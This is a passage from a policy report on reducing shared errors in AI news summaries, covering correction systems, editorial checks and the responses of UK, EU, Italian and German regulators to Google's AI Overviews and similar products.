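The second model's accuracy matters more here than its independence. If it were wrong 5% of the time, then even with errors completely unrelated to the first model's, adding it would reduce harm only if misleading everyone were more than about 3.6 times as bad as misleading half. If it were wrong only 2% of the time, that threshold would fall to two, even with the correlation still at 0.3. The average share misled would stay at 2%, and only about six stories in 1,000 would mislead everyone.

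The owner could also give the second model to a tenth of the readers. The average share misled would rise only to 2.3%. For about half the stories the first model gets wrong, some people in town would have the correct version.

Using the second model as a check gives the best results in the table, though the figures assume that the person is always right and that the two models always make the same error when both are wrong. In 40 of the 50 stories the person checks, the first model was already right. A newsroom might accept that much extra work for its bullet points. A chatbot company can't have people check answers to millions of different questions, but it could show readers both versions or decline to summarise the story.

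### Waiting on breaking news

Withholding summaries of breaking news removes a large share of joint errors with a fairly small loss of coverage. In the invented audit in the previous section, breaking news made up 10% of the stories but 20 of the 24 joint errors. Google told AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, that it already limits AI Overviews for such searches (*Delibera n. 104/26/CONS*, 2026).

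Real-world evidence is less direct. Chatbots repeated more false claims in NewsGuard's tests after they stopped declining to answer questions, but they also gained web search, which may explain part of the rise.

The length of the delay matters too. A one-hour delay would have been enough to avoid repeating the false tariff headline, but not the invented Poilievre quotation, which went uncorrected for more than two weeks.

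Readers often need information most in the first hour after news breaks. If a summariser shows nothing about a tsunami, people may turn to rumours on social media, so linking to the official warning would be safer.

### Quotations and links

A program can check that every passage in quotation marks appears word for word in the cited article. This takes little computing power and would have caught Perplexity's misquotation "drastic pay reductions". It can't catch a fabricated quotation that appears in the article itself, or an accurate quotation attributed to the wrong person.

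Links let readers check a summary against its sources, but fewer than half of chatbot news users regularly open them. According to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*, people rarely click once they feel they have an answer, and moving the links higher probably wouldn't change this. Showing the source's sentence beside each important claim might work better, because readers wouldn't have to leave the page. But it would make summaries longer and give people one less reason to visit the publisher.

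Google has argued that strict attribution could make its answers worse. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, reports Google's concern that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. A list that long would also hide how many separate reports the links are based on, which is what a reader most needs to know.

### Editors

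An editor who compares an AI draft with the original can catch false statements and lost qualifiers, though the Sacramento Bee's reporters missed a mistake in such a review.

Yu and colleagues point out that even a careful editor can't see the sources that an AI research tool left out. Newsrooms could save the tool's searches and results with each draft so that editors can see where it looked. The Council of Europe likewise recommends that editors oversee the processes that produce AI text as well as the text itself.

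The EU's AI Act normally requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. The exemption encourages review, but it also means that AI text can return to a summariser without a label. China requires both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated text. A summariser could use the hidden labels to avoid counting AI text as a second source, though they don't make an article more accurate.

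### Reporters outside the shared system

Every safeguard described so far needs somebody who knows what happened from a source other than the summariser. If the local newspaper closes, a false report of a council vote may go unchallenged, no matter how many models the chatbot company compares.

Separate reporting is expensive, and AI summaries may reduce the money available for it. AGCOM says data from Italian publishers show that the summaries make people significantly less likely to visit the original sites. Google disagrees, and told AGCOM that its products help people discover pages they would otherwise have missed and send valuable visitors to publishers.

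In December 2025 Google began piloting commercial partnerships with some news publishers around the world. Payments from such partnerships could support more reporting, but if they go mainly to large publishers, they may do little for a town's only reporter.

### The case for one good summariser

A single summariser can be easier to repair than many. As calculated earlier, somebody is more likely to report a mistake when it has a large audience. The report will probably come sooner, too. Suppose 100,000 people ask about the council vote over ten hours, and one in 10,000 reports a mistake. A single summariser will typically get its first report after about an hour. If the company corrects the answer at once, about 10,000 people will have read the false version. If ten equally popular products make the same mistake, each has only 1,000 readers an hour and may not get a report until the end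 of the day, when nearly everyone has read it.

One large company can also afford more testing than ten small ones, and outside auditors have only one product to examine. These are good reasons to prefer one accurate summariser to several poor ones that share most of their mistakes anyway. The argument is weaker for framing, because no single correction would suit everyone. It also holds only if the company can find the error and reach the people who saw it. Rival companies could get some of the same benefit by sharing error reports, so that all ten would learn of the council vote error from a single complaint.

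### What a correction needs

An AI company would need a record of each answer about current events in order to withdraw a false one, as a wire service withdraws a report. The record would have to include the time, the model version, the articles retrieved and the number of people who saw the answer.

Google now gives publishers a small part of this record. InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026) reports that Google has begun testing figures on how often a site's pages appear in AI answers, and in which countries. The local newspaper could learn that its article on the council vote appeared in AI answers 5,000 times, but not what Google told readers.

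Publishers also need a way to report errors. Several asked the CMA to make Google accept requests for corrections when it misattributes their work. Google replied that its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons already deal with systematic problems. The CMA accepted that publishers can't see what Google learns from the buttons, but decided that a special complaints process would be too burdensome, because Google indexes several billion websites. That is a fair objection to a process open to every website, but one that only let news publishers report specific false statements about their own articles would be much smaller.

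Under the CMA's rules, a publisher that is still unhappy can withdraw the affected page from AI answers. This may stop Google from using the article, but it doesn't correct the falsehood. Google pointed out that withdrawing pages wouldn't solve systematic problems, because its answers vary from one search to the next.

Lastly, somebody has to tell readers about the error. A chatbot could put a notice in the conversation where the false answer appeared, and a phone maker could send a corrected alert to everyone who received the first one. Search users are harder to reach because many of them don't sign in. Readers would start to ignore the notices if they got too many, so companies would probably have to reserve them for errors that could affect somebody's safety, money, vote or reputation. Neither Google's buttons nor the CMA's requirement provides for such notices, and no large AI company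 appears to have announced a regular system for sending them.

### What regulators had done by December 2026

Regulators have mostly approached AI summaries as a problem of competition or media diversity. Few of their measures deal directly with false statements.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Accuracy | Payment | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK rules on Google's use of publishers' content | Mostly in force | Partly, through attribution | Indirectly, through bargaining power | A minor consideration |
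| EU antitrust case against Google | Open | No | Yes | Indirectly |
| Italian and German referrals under EU platform law | Sent to the European Commission | One of the risks raised | Raised by publishers | Main concern |
| ChatGPT's new duties under EU platform law | Start in January 2027 | Where errors create a systemic risk | No | Yes, as a systemic risk |
| German media-law rulings | Issued in July 2026 | No | No | Yes |
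| Munich court judgment | Google says it will appeal | Yes, for false claims that harm a company | No | No |

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which allows it to set rules for that company alone. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* sets out the first rule, which dates from 3 June 2026. Publishers can withhold their content from Google's AI features, both for training models and for writing individual answers. Google may not lower their ordinary search ranking for doing so, or obtain the withheld content from elsewhere. It must also take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately.

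Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026, and control over individual pages follows in March 2027. Google began testing an opt-out switch in Britain on the day of the decision and plans to offer it worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

The CMA dropped the part of its proposal that would have done most for accuracy, a requirement that Google disclose measurements of how factual its AI answers are. Google objected that this would reveal sensitive information to competitors and be of no use to publishers. The CMA agreed that singling out Google could put it at a disadvantage, because readers would have no figures for other products, and said it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services. Google now only has to explain how it checks and measures accuracy. Requiring the same measurements from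 every large summariser would have avoided that disadvantage, but this rule covers only Google.

The rule doesn't require Google to pay for content either. The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' negotiating position and says it may take further action if they don't get a fair deal.

Opting out of Google's AI features could increase or reduce shared errors. Suppose five news sites cover a council vote, four using the same agency report and one using its own reporter. If the fifth site opts out, Google's summary loses its only source independent of the agency. But people who want that site's account then have to visit it, which may help it keep its reporter. Publishers face a difficult choice, because sites that opt out get no visitors from those features.

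On 23 September 2026, the CMA opened a consultation on a further proposal, which concerns users' choice of search service. The CMA's *Google's general search services* (2026) shows that it published the responses in October and was still analysing them afterwards. KGI had criticised the CMA's earlier proposals for doing little to help rivals, for example by letting them reuse search results. Such reuse would give people more search engines to choose from, but engines with the same results would still lead readers to the same articles.

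**EU competition law.** In December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal case on whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers or gives itself privileged access to their content. The Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* describes the concern as distorted competition, including with rival AI developers. The case has no legal deadline. In September 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they would use Google's new opt-out, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

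Publishers mainly want payment and control. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, reports that five French associations added a complaint on 29 October. They argue that they depend on Google to reach readers while Google uses their work in features likely to replace visits to their sites. Stanciuc (2026), in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, reports that a French press association had already asked the national competition authority to make Google pay.

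A separate EU decision in July 2026 found that Google favours its own services in search, but the decision did not cover AI Overviews (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

**EU platform law.** The Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to media pluralism. In April 2026 AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, asked the European Commission to examine AI Overviews and AI Mode under this law, after Italian newspaper publishers complained about invented information, unpaid use of their work and the loss of diverse sources. AGCOM was also concerned that small publishers with minority views might disappear from the answers, and that people get AI Overviews without choosing them. Germany's regulator has sent the Commission a similar request.

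Google questioned AGCOM's power to demand the information but answered anyway. It said its AI features choose sources by the same standards as ordinary search, and that people and automated systems both check the answers. AGCOM decided Google's response did not fully resolve its concerns, especially about pluralism.

OpenAI, too, will soon have to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks, as the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) explains. This could become the most useful EU measure against shared errors, because a risk that is small for each reader may be large for a whole country. To assess that larger risk, OpenAI and its auditors would have to measure how many people receive the same false answer, not just how often ChatGPT is wrong.

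**German media law.** In July 2026 Germany's media regulators ruled that AI answers are the provider's own content. They found that Google had broken transparency rules and discriminated against other media by placing its summaries above their links. Perplexity's violations were narrower and included missing transparency information. The Decoder reports that both companies had a month to appeal. More visible links could lead people to more outlets, but the rules don't require those outlets to have done their own reporting.

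A Munich court had reached a similar view of AI Overviews in May. According to the headnotes to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google is directly liable when the summaries make false claims that violate a company's rights. This gives Google a strong reason to correct such claims quickly, though it could also avoid the risk by making the summaries say less about companies. The judgment gives less protection to readers misled by a false report of a petrol shortage, because the report may not harm any particular company enough for it to sue.
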